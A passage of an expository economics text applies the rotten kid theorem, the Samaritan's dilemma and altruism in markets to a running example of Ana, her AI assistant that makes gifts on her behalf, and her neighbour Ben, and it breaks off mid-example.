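Economists have two central theorems about markets in which people care only about their own consumption. The first welfare theorem is that, under standard conditions, competitive markets lead to an efficient outcome. The second is that they can lead to any efficient outcome if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. Archibald and Donaldson (1976), in *Non-Paternalism and the Basic Theorems of Welfare Economics*, studied what happens to these theorems when people care about others and respect their preferences.

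The first theorem fails when people care about each other. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) shows that altruists often behave in markets exactly as selfish people would. This happens when concern for others doesn't change how a person ranks goods for their own use. Ana's fondness for Ben doesn't affect whether she prefers rye bread to white, and buying a loaf at the going price doesn't noticeably change what he can afford. So the market reaches the same outcome as if everyone were selfish, which is efficient in private utility but may not be in overall utility. If the market leaves Ana with 80 and Ben with 20, and both weights are 0.5, both would prefer her to give him some of her money. Trade can't achieve this, because each of them gets only what they pay for.

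Dufwenberg and colleagues conclude that, under their condition, market behaviour can't reveal whether people care about others. If Ana's assistant learned her preferences only from her shopping, it would find no sign that she cares about Ben and might treat her as selfish.

Between two people, a gift solves the problem, but gifts may not be enough when several people care about the same person. In an example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two neighbours have 1 unit each, Ben has nothing, and each neighbour values a unit for Ben at two thirds of a unit for themselves. Neither will give alone, since that means losing 1 to gain 0.67, but if both gave everything, each would lose 1 and gain 1.33. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, compares the recipient's income to a public good, because one donor's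 gift also benefits the others. Winter gave an example in 1969 in which the same group, free to make gifts, could settle on either an efficient or an inefficient outcome.

The second theorem holds up much better. Winter extended it to people who benefit from each other's private utility, and Hori has since proved a more general version. Dufwenberg and colleagues also allow some envy and spite, as long as any increase in resources could be shared out so that everyone is better off. They prove that under this condition, which they call social monotonicity, every outcome efficient in overall utility is also efficient in private utility.

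They illustrate what happens without the condition by imagining a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom subtracts twice the other's private utility from their own. If both eat enough to have a private utility of 1, each has an overall utility of −1. If they throw all the food away, both are at 0, and neither can do better without making the other worse off. Throwing the food away is therefore efficient, and an assistant that aimed only for efficiency in overall utility could meet its goal by doing this.

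### When feelings alone do no harm

People can care about each other without creating problems they have to solve together. Ray and Vohra prove that if people affect each other only through how well off they are, any equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour) is efficient. The proof assumes that people's feelings about each other don't make their well-being rise or fall without limit, or allow several possible levels of well-being for the same behaviour.

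Suppose Ana and Ben each choose a book to read in the evening. Her choice affects him only through how much she enjoys the book, and his affects her in the same way. As long as ab is below 1, the solved formula shows that each does best by choosing the book they enjoy most. If they like each other, this is best for both. The theorem also holds if Ben mildly dislikes Ana. Her enjoyment may then annoy him, but she could avoid that only by reading a book she enjoys less, which would leave her worse off.

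Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, state a condition for larger groups called "non-explosive mutual affection". If we change people's overall utilities by any amounts and then recalculate each person's utility from everyone else's new level, the recalculated change must fall short of the original change for at least one person whose utility we changed. For example, if we raised Ana's utility by 1, it might be only 0.6 higher after the recalculation. Otherwise, a change in everyone's mood could sustain itself without any outside cause. For two people, the condition is that ab is below 1.

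Bergstrom devised an example for Ray and Vohra in which hatred is too strong for the theorem to apply. Hatfield and McCoy each get utility equal to the whiskey they drink, up to a limit of 1, minus twice the other's overall utility. Both weights are −2, so their product ab is 4. Solving for the utilities gives each man minus a third of what he drinks plus two thirds of what the other drinks. Each therefore does best by drinking nothing, and both end up with a utility of 0. If both drank the limit, each would have a utility of one third.

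The theorem covers little of what Ana's assistant does, because most of its actions affect Ben directly. When it sends him money, outbids him for a market stall or rents out the garden next to his café, it changes his private utility as well as Ana's. Heifetz and colleagues trace earlier examples of inefficiency among altruists to such direct effects, including Arrow's model, where people give each other gifts, and Pearce's, where they share a cake.

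The two farmers in the pesticide game show how this can make moderate goodwill ineffective. Suppose each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4. If Bala uses the gentler method, Anil values using the pesticide at 4.4 and the gentler method at 4.2. If Bala uses the pesticide, Anil still values the pesticide more, at 2.8 compared with 2.6. Bala faces the same choice, so both use the pesticide and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both used the gentler method. If each had an assistant that took the other farmer's choice as given, both assistants would keep choosing the pesticide until the weights passed 0.5. An agreement that both farmers could enforce would stop the spraying at any lower weight, even zero.

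## Predict how bystanders will respond: the rotten kid theorem

The two farmers would stop spraying if someone who loved them both shared out the money after the harvest. Suppose Anil and Bala have an aunt with 12. She cares about each nephew as much as about herself, so she gives them enough to leave all three with the same amount. If both farmers use the gentler method, they earn 3 each, so the family has 18 and each person gets 6. If only Anil sprays, he earns 4 and Bala earns 1, so the family has 17 and each person gets about 5.7. If both spray, the family has 16 and each person gets about 5.3. Even if Anil cares only about himself, he ends up with more by not spraying, whatever Bala does.

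Becker called the general result the rotten kid theorem. He argued that if one person cares enough about everyone else in a group to give them money, even the selfish members do best by maximising the group's total income. The same holds for envious members. Anil can't get ahead of Bala by spraying, because the aunt would even things out and both would end up poorer. Becker had families in mind, but he also applied the argument to a charitable person and the unrelated people that person supports, which would include Ana and Ben.

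In most of the earlier figures, Ben's behaviour was taken as given. If the theorem holds for him, Ana's goodwill also gives him a reason to want her assistant to succeed.

### The proof when money is all that matters

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) presents the argument as a two-stage game. In the first stage, everyone chooses an action. The actions, a, determine each person's income and therefore total income, m(a). In the second stage, the altruist sees the incomes and makes gifts. There is only one good, which we can treat as money, and each recipient cares only about their own final amount.

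For Ana and Ben, the proof has three steps:

1. As long as Ana is giving Ben something, she can reach her favourite division of the total by adjusting the gift. His final amount therefore depends only on the total, and we can write it as x_B(m).
2. If Ana wants Ben to have more when there is more to share, x_B(m) rises with m.
3. Ben knows this when he acts, so he gets the most for himself by making m(a) as large as possible.

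At α = 0.5, x_B(m) is m/3. Suppose Ben could lure away one of Ana's customers, which would earn him 3 and cost her 6. He would then have 23 and she would have 74, a total of 97. She would cut her gift from 13.3 to 9.3, leaving him with 32.3. That is 1 less than if he did nothing, so he leaves the customer alone. Now suppose he could give up 3 worth of his own trade to do something that earns Ana 6. The total would be 103 and her gift would rise to 17.3, leaving him with 34.3. That is 1 more than if he did nothing, so he helps her.

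At α = 0.1, Ana gives Ben nothing in any of these cases. He ends up with 23 if he takes the customer and 17 if he helps her, so he takes the customer and doesn't help. Her mild concern still affects what her assistant does, but it gives him no reason to treat her better.

Friedman points out that Ana doesn't need to know who caused the change, so her response need not be a deliberate punishment or reward. If the customer had left by chance and Ben had found 3 in the street, she would have cut her gift by just as much. In his example, a boy would enjoy kicking his little sister. A parent who notices only how happy each child is will still adjust spending on them so that the kick leaves him worse off, unless he gains more from it than she loses.

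That exception means the theorem rules out only wasteful harm. If Ben could earn 6 by costing Ana 3, he would do it, because the total would rise to 103 and both would end up richer.

Ana also doesn't have to threaten or promise anything. She makes whatever gift she prefers when the time comes, and Ben only has to predict it. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 1989) explains that the result doesn't require the altruist to commit to an incentive plan in advance.

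If he does, he becomes a useful ally. Suppose he notices a fault in Ana's assistant that is about to cost her 12. At α = 0.5, he would gain by spending any amount under 12 of his own money to prevent it, because her gift would rise to cover two thirds of what he spent. At α = 0.1, he wouldn't spend anything.

### A checklist for the theorem

An assessor who wants to rely on this result should check five conditions.

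- **Gifts reach everyone concerned.** If Ben can earn 3 by costing a stranger 6, and Ana doesn't support the stranger, Ben ends up 1 richer and Ana 2 richer. The theorem then gives them a shared interest in the harm. Her gifts also have to continue whatever Ben does. If he could earn 15 by costing Ana 30, he would have 35 and she would have 50. She would want him to have only 28.3 of that total, so she would give him nothing, and he would keep 35 instead of the 33.3 he would otherwise have had. Her gifts deter a small raid but not one five times as large. Bergstrom avoids this problem by assuming that the altruist is rich enough to keep giving in every case.
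- **Income is all that matters.** If Ben also cares about sleep, leisure or where he lives, he may gain from an action that leaves the two of them worse off overall.
- **Each person's welfare is a normal good to the altruist.** A normal good is one that people buy more of when they are richer. If Ana gave Ben so much less when the total rose that he ended up poorer, he would do best by keeping the total down.
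- **The altruist moves last.** If Ana has already handed over the 13.3, Ben can take her customer and keep the whole 3.
- **The altruist can see how people fare.** Suppose Ben takes the customer and hides the 3 he earns. Ana sees that she has 74 and thinks he has 20, so she gives him 11.3. He ends up with 34.3, and the harm has paid off.

The condition about income is the hardest to meet, because almost everything an assistant or a neighbour does affects something besides money.

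### The wife and the night-light

Becker thought his theorem also covered harms that aren't financial. His example was a husband who reads in bed, which Bergstrom develops into a story to show where the reasoning goes wrong. The husband controls the family budget and gives his wife a generous share. Because he loves her, he turns his light out earlier than he otherwise would, but still later than she would like. While he is out, an electrician offers to disconnect the light permanently. The wife is entirely selfish, dislikes the light and is sure her husband would never find out why it had stopped working.

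By Becker's reasoning, she should refuse. Losing the light would make her husband worse off, much as a drop in family income would. He would then give her less, and she would lose more than she gained from the extra sleep.

Bergstrom shows that for reasonable preferences she may do better to accept. A simple version with made-up numbers uses the same formula as Ana's. The couple have 100 to spend, and the husband gives his wife's private utility half the weight of his own. When he can read, he gets 10% more out of everything he consumes. Because she is tired, she gets 5% less out of everything she consumes. With the light working, he therefore chooses the division that maximises

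ln(1.1x_H) + 0.5 ln(0.95x_W).

The 1.1 and the 0.95 only add constants, so he gives her a third of the money whether the light works or not. The last two columns show how much money each of them would need to be equally well off without the light.

| | Husband's money | Wife's money | Husband's well-being | Wife's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light works | 66.7 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 31.7 |
| Light disconnected | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

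The light benefits him far more than it bothers her. But she gets the same money either way and sleeps better without it, so she should let the electrician in.

She gains because disconnecting the light lets her husband raise her well-being with less sacrifice of his own. While the light works, each unit of money he gives her lowers his well-being by 1.1 units and raises hers by only 0.95, so he gives up about 1.16 units of well-being for each unit she gains. Once the light is gone, he gives up exactly 1. He is also worse off, which would normally lead him to provide less for her, but with these numbers the smaller sacrifice per unit matters more. Bergstrom calls this a substitution effect, as when a shopper buys more of something because its price has dropped.

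Becker would be right if the light were worth a fixed sum of money to each of them, say a gain of 6 for him and a loss of 3 for her. With the light working, their well-being would add up to 103, and he would want her to have a third of it, or 34.3. He would therefore give her 37.3 in money, which more than makes up for her lost sleep, so she would send the electrician away. So the earlier claim that such a husband more than compensates his wife also depends on the kind of harm the light does.

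Ben faces a similar choice when Ana's assistant rents out her garden for parties. If the parties only lose his café some customers, he has no reason to object as long as Ana earns more than he loses and is giving to him. But if they keep him awake and spoil his enjoyment of everything else, he may gain by complaining anonymously to the council, even if Ana benefits from the parties much more than they harm him.

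### Bergstrom's condition

Bergstrom worked out how far the theorem extends. Each person's private utility has to have the form

u_i = A(a)x_i + B_i(a),

where x_i is the money spent on person i and a again stands for everyone's actions. The term B_i(a) is the direct effect of those actions on person i, such as a fixed loss from noise, and it can differ from person to person. A(a) is how much private utility each unit of money buys, and it has to be the same for everyone.

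Adding up the private utilities gives

Σu_i = A(a)m(a) + ΣB_i(a).

Moving one unit of money from Ana to Ben then always takes A(a) from her private utility and adds A(a) to his, so she gives up one unit of utility for each unit he gains. Ben's actions can change how much utility there is to share and how useful money is to everybody, but they can't change this one-for-one rate. He can therefore get more only by raising the total, which is what Ana wants too.

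We can also picture this on a graph with Ana's private utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. For each set of actions, the possible divisions form a straight line. Under Bergstrom's condition the lines are all parallel, so the one with the highest sum lies outside all the others and everyone prefers it. In the night-light example the lines cross. If the husband kept all the money, his utility would be 110 with the light and 100 without it. If the wife had it all, hers would be 95 with the light and 100 without it. Economists therefore say that the theorem needs transferable utility, meaning that people can pass well-being to each other at a fixed rate that no one's actions can change.

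The condition still holds with the logarithm in Ben's private utility. He makes the same choices whether we measure his well-being as x_B or as ln(x_B), so we can use x_B and treat the logarithm as part of how Ana weighs his interests.

*Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) studies a more general game in which the altruist may give something other than money, such as time. In this game, an altruist who moves last is sure to get her favourite outcome, whatever her exact preferences, if and only if no selfish person can manipulate the price of their own well-being. Dijkstra also finds that when the selfish people move first, the result is Pareto efficient only if it is the altruist's favourite. So if a bystander manipulates the price and the altruist doesn't get her favourite outcome, someone could have been better off without anyone else being worse off.

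### Moving house and other all-or-nothing choices

Big decisions are especially likely to violate the condition. Bergstrom reports that Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak showed in 2003 that the theorem fails dramatically when families make discrete choices, such as whether to move or have a child.

Bergstrom explains crossing lines with an example that shows how this can happen. A household has $3 and can spend $2 of it on something that two people, Carol and Dave, will share. Without the purchase, each gets one unit of private utility from every dollar they receive. With it, Carol gets 2 units from every dollar and Dave gets 4, but only $1 is left to divide.

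Now add a parent who cares equally about Carol and Dave and uses the log formula, and so always splits the remaining money in half. Each child is at 1.5 without the purchase, which would move Carol to 1 and Dave to 2. The parent would rather not buy it, because when the two start out equal, Carol's loss matters more than Dave's gain of the same size. But Dave will sign the contract if he can do so before the parent hands out the money.

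Ben's largest decisions, such as whether to close the café or move to another town, could change what money is worth to him in the same way. Ana's assistant can predict fairly well how he will respond to a chance to earn 3 at her expense, but it should be much less confident about a decision that changes his whole way of life.

### Attempts to relax the condition

In Bergstrom's formula, a person's tenth unit of money adds as much private utility as the first, but for most people extra money matters less the more they have. Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, show that the theorem can still hold in that case. They allow each person's private utility to be a concave function of Bergstrom's expression, meaning one that rises more and more slowly. In exchange, they require the altruist to treat people's utilities as substitutes, meaning that if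 one person becomes more expensive to help and she receives just enough money to keep her overall utility the same, she provides more for the others.

Ana's formula passes this test because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each person. So if noise always harms Ben as much as losing 3 units of money, we can write his private utility as ln(x_B − 3) and the theorem still holds. But Gugl and Leroux keep Bergstrom's restriction on how people rank their options, and the wife who gets 5% less out of everything still gains by disconnecting the light.

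Another extension looked more promising at first. Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva argued in 1999 that children who each pay towards a shared good will provide the right amount of it, even without transferable utility, as long as every child pays something. The parent shares out the remaining money afterwards, so each child cares only about the total spent on the shared good.

Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”*, accept the mathematics but show that the result almost never applies, because each child wants a different total spent on the shared good and the family can choose only one. Suppose a family has 100, the parent splits whatever is left equally, and each child's private utility is ln(x) plus a weight times the logarithm of the amount spent on the shared good. A child with a weight of 1 wants the family to spend 50 on it, while a child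 with a weight of 0.5 wants 33.3. If the first child can afford to, they pay the whole 50 and the other pays nothing. A parent who cares equally about both would have chosen about 42.9.

The result does hold for identical children whom the parent treats the same, and in a few other special cases. Neighbours are rarely so similar. If Ben and another neighbour both pay towards better street lighting and Ana supports them both, her assistant shouldn't expect them to settle on the amount she would choose.

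### What families did in the laboratory

Researchers can test the theorem's prediction with real families. In a public goods experiment, each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a pot. Money in the pot is worth more to the group but less to the person who put it there. A selfish child who expects a parent to even out the money at home should therefore pay in as much as possible when playing with family.

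Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, ran such an experiment with parents and children. Both contributed more when grouped with members of their own family. This fits both the theorem and ordinary affection, since children who care about their parents would also give more to them than to strangers.

Other results from the project are less favourable. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* summarises a 1997 paper by the same team, which found that children gave less than their parents and generally contributed less as they repeated the game. If the children had learned that helping the family also benefited them, they should have given more with practice, or at least no less. But they may have reasonably assumed that their laboratory earnings wouldn't affect their pocket money, so the experiment is a weak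 test of how people behave when they expect the gifts to adjust.

More recently, Da Silva (2024), in *Reevaluating the Rotten Kid Theorem*, simulated the night-light story 1,000 times with a couple who had various cognitive biases. The husband's contributions fell on average, and the biases had unpredictable effects on how well off the couple were. These results depend on the biases built into the simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often real families behave this way. They do illustrate how much the theorem relies on careful reasoning. Ben has to give up an immediate gain of 3 because he foresees that taking it would reduce a gift he hasn't received yet by 4.

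### What Ana's assistant would have to know and do

An AI that makes the gifts could meet some of these conditions better than a person. It could check everyone's circumstances each week and recalculate what Ana would want to give. But whether Ben has a reason to cooperate depends on the rule the AI follows, and several rules that look equally generous have very different effects. The next table, which is inferred from the model, shows what Ben ends up with under five rules if he does nothing, if he takes Ana's customer, and if he gives up 3 to earn her 6.

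| What the assistant does | Ben does nothing | Ben earns 3, Ana loses 6 | Ben loses 3, Ana earns 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings him up to a third of the total | 33.3 | 32.3 | 34.3 |
| Sends him 13.3 whatever happens | 33.3 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| Tops him up to 33.3 whatever happens | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Sends health goods for a paternalistic Ana | 34.4 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Sends nothing | 20 | 23 | 17 |

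Only the first rule makes him want to help her. A fixed monthly payment leaves him as free to profit at her expense as if she gave him nothing. A guaranteed minimum makes him indifferent to whether he helps her.

The row for health goods uses the earlier example in which Ana thinks Ben should spend three fifths of his money on health. It shows Ben's position as the equivalent amount of cash he could spend freely. If he takes her customer, she sends him 1.4 less in health goods, but he has 3 more to spend on leisure. Becker noted that his results also hold for earmarked gifts as long as the recipient still buys some of the same goods himself, but Ben no longer does. Ana's paternalism makes her gift larger, but it also removes Ben's reason to protect her income.

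The assistant must also adjust the gift by enough. Taking the customer earns Ben 3, and the full adjustment would cut his gift by 4. If the assistant makes less than three quarters of that adjustment, perhaps because Ana dislikes changing a gift once Ben relies on it, Ben gains by taking the customer. The American data on parents and children, in which gifts offset too little of the changes in income, suggest that many human givers adjust by much less than the full amount.

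The assistant can adjust the gift only if it knows what Ben has. Ben keeps all of any income he hides but only a third of the income the assistant sees, so he has a reason to hide even income from honest work that harms nobody. The assistant could watch his accounts and his café more closely, but Ben may reasonably prefer a smaller gift to being watched. If he could refuse to share the information and still get a gift based on a rough estimate, he would keep his privacy, but Ana would lose some of the protection she has under the theorem.

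An explicit agreement could solve the night-light problem, but better information could not, because the husband would still give his wife a third even if he knew exactly how tired she was. Suppose Ana's garden parties affect her and Ben as the light affected the couple, and a complaint from him would end them. The assistant could offer him an extra 3 for as long as the parties continue and he doesn't complain. Measured by the amount of money that would leave each of them equally well off without the parties, Ana would have 70.0 instead of 66.7 and Ben 34.5 instead of 33.3. He could still complain if the payments stopped, which gives her a reason to keep making them. This goes beyond the theorem, since Ana is now paying for his cooperation as well as acting on her concern for him. But an assistant that can make such offers needn't rely on her goodwill to align everyone's interests.

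Finally, Ben has to know how the gifts work. If the assistant adjusts them perfectly but he thinks they are fixed, he will take the customer and be surprised when the next gift is smaller. The assistant could tell him that his gift depends on how both of them are doing. An assessor can check whether he understands by asking how much he would expect to lose if Ana lost 30 on the stock market. At α = 0.5, the correct answer is 10. If he says her loss wouldn't affect him, the assessor shouldn't expect him to look after her interests.

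## Check whether bystanders can exploit the goodwill

So far we have assumed that Ben earns his 20 without effort. Now suppose running the café is hard work and lowers his private utility by 0.3. With an amount x, his private utility is ln(x) − 0.3 if he works and ln(x) if he doesn't. Without Ana he would work, because otherwise he would have nothing.

Ana's α is 0.5, and at the end of the year her assistant brings Ben up to a third of what they have together. If he works, they have 100 and he gets 33.3. If he quits, they have 80 and he still gets 26.7. Ben values 33.3 with the work the same as 24.7 without it, so he quits, and Ana is left with 53.3 instead of 66.7. The same way of giving that made Ben protect Ana's income in the last section makes him give up his own income here.

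The economist James Buchanan named the problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which the Independent Review reprinted in 2025. He distinguished between passive and active Samaritans. Dijkstra explains that a passive Samaritan's own life is affected only by how much he gives away, while an active one also minds if the recipient takes the money and doesn't work. Ana is passive because her formula doesn't include how Ben spends his day.

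If Ana would give Ben something whether or not he works, how generous she is doesn't affect his decision to quit. Quitting reduces his final amount by a fifth, whatever his share, so he quits if working lowers his utility by more than 0.22. Ben can exploit Ana's goodwill even when it is too weak for her to help him while he works. At α = 0.24, she would give him nothing while he earned 20, but would send him 15.5 if he quit. He prefers to quit because working to earn 20 is worth the same to him as receiving 14.8 without working.

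But quitting isn't always wasteful. If the burden of working exceeded about 0.56 for Ben, perhaps because of a bad back, no gift that persuaded him to work would leave both of them better off than if he quit. An assessor who sees him quit therefore needs to know how hard the work was for him.

### Give before he decides

Ana could give Ben 17 at the start of the year instead. If he works, he has 37, which is worth 27.4 to him after allowing for the effort. That is more than the 26.7 he could get by quitting in the original arrangement, and Ana keeps 63.

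| Arrangement | Does Ben work? | Ana's amount | Ben's amount | Ben's amount, allowing for effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gifts | Yes | 80 | 20 | 14.8 |
| The assistant gives at the end of the year | No | 53.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 13.3 in advance and nothing more | Yes | 66.7 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| 17 in advance | Yes | 63 | 37 | 27.4 |

Ana would most like to promise 13.3 and nothing more. Ben would work, because otherwise he would have only 13.3, but he would be worse off than when he could exploit her. So a promise that solves the principal's problem can still make the bystander worse off, even if he remains better off than with no gifts.

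The two advance gifts also differ in how firm Ana has to be. If Ben quits after receiving 13.3, she will want to send him another 13.3, and if he expects her to do that, he will quit. If she gives him 17, she doesn't have to refuse him more, because he prefers working for the equivalent of 27.4 to quitting and being topped up to 26.7. In this example, any advance gift above 16 works without a threat to withhold more. This result comes from the model, and Ana can use it only if she knows roughly how much Ben dislikes the work.

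In ProMarket's account of Buchanan's essay, the remedy is for the Samaritan to stop helping until the recipient makes an effort, even though it hurts him to see the recipient go hungry in the meantime. Buchanan called the willingness to do this strategic courage and thought modern people too "soft" to show it. His Samaritan gives to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no pleasure from giving itself. Someone who enjoys giving enough may be content to support a person who never works, in which case there is no dilemma.

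### Saving too little

Ben can exploit Ana without giving up work if he spends his money before she decides how much to give him. Suppose he has 40 to last two years, and Ana, who has 80, will help him only in the second. His utility is the sum of the logarithms of what he spends each year. Without help, he would spend 20 a year. With Ana's help, he ends up with 33.3 in the second year if he saves 20 and 26.7 if he saves nothing, so he spends the whole 40 in the first year.

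Most of what Ana loses here goes to Ben. A small part is wasted because he spends unevenly across the two years. If she had promised him a fixed 26 for the second year, he would have spent 33 in each year and both would have been slightly better off. But the same incentive can also keep Ben from making a good investment. If he could put money into the café and get back 1.9 times as much in the second year, he still wouldn't invest, because the return would have to more than double his money for him to give up any spending in the first year.

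Lindbeck and Weibull's *Altruism and Time Consistency* (1988) analyses this sort of free riding between people who care about each other, between a welfare office and its client, and between two units of one organisation. They suggest that compulsory social security might reduce it among individuals, since people who have to save can't reach old age with nothing. They also connect it to what the economist János Kornai called soft budget constraints, where part of an organisation overspends because it expects to be rescued.

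*The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) considers a selfish child who makes two choices before a parent's gift arrives. One affects the whole family's income, and the other is how much to save. If the parent will give in the second period, the child makes the choice that is best for family income but saves too little. Expecting a gift could likewise lead Ben to take care with Ana's customers but neglect his own savings.

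Undersaving is less certain when the helper doesn't know everything. Lagerlöf (1999) showed that slight uncertainty can lead to a nearly efficient outcome, or even to too much saving, so an assessor should be cautious about predicting that Ben will squander his money. The result also suggests that an assistant that knows everything about Ben's finances could make undersaving worse by removing the uncertainty.

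### Who should move last?

Dijkstra shows that whether to give before or after Ben acts depends on the kind of action. The rotten kid theorem seems to support giving afterward and the Samaritan's dilemma seems to support giving beforehand, but each applies to a different kind of action.

An altruist who moves first gets her favourite outcome if the recipient's action, on balance, affects only the recipient. Once Ana has fixed the gift, Ben's decision to work or not doesn't change her own 66.7. He gets all the benefit of working and bears all the burden, so he makes the choice she would want. Moving last gets her that outcome only if recipients can't change how much money it takes to make them better off. Ben can change this by quitting, because when he is tired from work, Ana has to give up 1.35 units of money to help him as much as 1 unit would if he were rested.

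Ben's choice about the customer from the last section, which would earn him 3 and cost Ana 6, shows the opposite pattern.

| Ben's choice | Gift fixed in advance | Gift decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take Ana's customer | He takes the customer | He leaves the customer alone |
| Whether to do tiring work | He works | He quits |

Neither method prevents some actions, because they hurt the altruist and also change how much the altruist must give up to make the recipient better off. In the night-light story, the wife will let the electrician in whether her husband fixes her share beforehand or decides it afterwards.

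By Dijkstra's account, Jack Hirshleifer was the first to point out, in a 1977 comment on Becker, that the parent gets her favourite outcome only if the child acts first. He used the example of *King Lear*, in which Lear gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and only then finds out how they mean to treat him. If he had waited to see how they treated him before giving it away, they would have had a reason to be kind.

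Ana can sometimes have both advantages. Dijkstra notes that an altruist who moves first may promise payment for behaviour that helps others, such as chores, instead of an unconditional sum. Ana's assistant could give Ben 17 regardless of what he earns, and promise to raise or lower the gift by two thirds of any gain or loss he causes her. If he took the customer, he would gain 3 and lose 4 of his gift, so he wouldn't do it. If he worked harder, he would keep everything he earned. The assistant would need to know which of Ana's losses Ben caused. If it made him share her stock market losses too, he would bear a risk he couldn't control.

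### What she wants now and what she would have promised

Designers could build the assistant to do what Ana wants at each moment, or what she would have wished to promise beforehand. Suppose she tells it in January to send Ben 13.3 and no more. By December he has quit and she wants to send more. An assistant that follows her wishes in December will send it, so if Ben understands how the assistant works, her January instruction has no effect on him.

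Economists call a plan time-consistent if the planner still wants to follow it when the time comes. Ana's January plan is not. Schmidtchen (1999), in *To Help or not to Help*, treats the Samaritan's dilemma as basically this problem. He considers punishing the recipient over repeated rounds, changing the structure of the game, and handing the decision to an agent, and finds that only handing it to an agent works. Buchanan had similarly recommended institutions that keep people from being personally involved in welfare decisions, according to Dughera and Marciano (2025) in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* studies an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, for evidence of how private organisations come to adopt such rules.

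An AI assistant could play this part more reliably than a committee. But it would have to refuse Ana control over her own money, and she might have a good reason for changing her mind. A milder version would let her decide to raise the gift at any time, with the increase taking effect the following year. Ben then couldn't count on a rescue this year, and Ana would never lose control for long.

Binding promises can also protect Ben if Ana later becomes less generous. *Parent-Bias* (Lichand and Thibaud, 2020) reports an experiment in Malawi in which parents planned how to share resources with their children over time. Almost a third planned to be more generous the further in the future the sharing was. Many later revised their plans in their own favour, even though the consumption was still in the future. If Ana is like these parents, an assistant that follows her latest wishes will send Ben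 less than she intended when he made his plans.

It is much safer for the assistant to act on what Ana actually promised than on what she might have promised. If the assistant decides in December that she would have wanted to refuse Ben, and he never heard of any such rule, the refusal can't affect the choice he has already made. He bears the full harm of the commitment, and nobody gets its benefit. An assistant could also easily infer promises its principal never made that happen to save the principal money. An assessor should therefore check that the bystander knew the rule before he made his choice.

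### An agent unlike the donor

Donor governments face the same question about agents when they choose between giving money to poor countries directly and letting organisations such as the World Bank allocate it. Svensson (1997), in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, argues that donors give partly according to the needs of the poor, so governments that expect aid have little reason to reduce poverty themselves. Attaching conditions could help, but only if the donor can bind itself to pay more when things go well than when they go badly; otherwise it will give in to need. He shows that everyone might do better if the donor tied its aid to projects or left part of the budget to an agency less averse to poverty than itself. An earlier version, *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (Svensson 1995), also reports some evidence that aid weakens governments' control of their spending and that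 their financial difficulties bring in more aid.

An example shows how a less sensitive agent can help everyone. Suppose Ana has put 60 in a fund for two neighbours, Ben and Cleo, who are in identical positions. Each can earn 20 at an effort cost of 0.3. Ana wants them to end up equal, and an assistant that copies her preferences divides the fund after seeing what they have earned.

If both work, each ends up with 50. But if Ben quits while Cleo works, the fund brings them both to 40, and he prefers 40 without the effort to 50 with it. If Cleo quits, he also prefers quitting and getting 30 to working and getting 40. Cleo reasons the same way, so both quit and get 30. If the assistant instead gives each of them 30 and ignores inequality, whoever works has 50, which is worth 37 after the effort, so both work. The fund still spends 60, and both neighbours are better off than under the exact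 copy of Ana's altruism.

But reducing the assistant's concern isn't always the right correction. Suppose Ben is Ana's only concern and her assistant acts at the end of the year as though α were 0.2. If he works and earns 20, it gives him nothing. If he quit, it would send him 13.3, less than the 14.8 his earnings are worth to him, so he works. By her own formula, Ana prefers this to supporting him while he doesn't work, but Ben loses all the benefit of her goodwill. The fund does better because the money is already set aside for the neighbours, and the agent decides only how to divide it.

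*Samaritan Agents?* (Hagen, 2003) found that the best agent may even be more sensitive to inequality than the donor. In the model, two countries choose how much to invest, and then the donor divides a fixed budget between them. A country that earns more gets less aid, much as if the donor had taxed part of its earnings and given the money to the other country, so both invest too little.

Hagen then assumes that aid does more good in one country than in the other, perhaps because of corruption. Suppose each unit of aid adds 1 to consumption in the first country and only 0.5 in the second. A unit that the second country earns for itself then saves the donor 2 units of aid, so the donor should encourage that country to invest by letting it keep more of the gains. But once the investments are made, a donor who isn't very worried about inequality prefers to send aid to the first country, where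 it does more good. This donor needs an agent who cares more about inequality. A donor who is very averse to inequality has the opposite problem and needs an agent who cares less, as in Svensson's model. A donor somewhere between these two gains nothing by delegating.

With logarithms like Ana's, the donor should choose the more sensitive agent. So whether the assistant should be more or less sensitive than Ana depends on the recipients' circumstances. No agent in Hagen's model does as well as a donor who can make a binding promise. Hagen notes that in 2001 the United States channelled more than a quarter of its aid through multilateral institutions, which he judges more averse to inequality than the American government. This fits his model better than Svensson's, although governments have many other reasons to use such institutions.

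An agent can also have its own incentive to give. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* examines the perverse effects that can arise when aid organisations are institutionally committed to transferring resources. An assistant whose developer rated it on how much it gave away would have a similar reason to keep giving to someone who was exploiting its principal.

### When kindness weakens a threat

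Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark described related cases in 1988, in which altruism can leave people worse off because it makes their threats less believable. For example, suppose Ana has 80 and Ben has 20. She can lend him 5, which he would turn into 9, and he would owe her 6. If he paid, she would end up with 81 and he with 23. If he refused, she would have 75 and he would have 29. She could then sue and get her 6 back, which would cost Ben 15 in all and leave him with 14.

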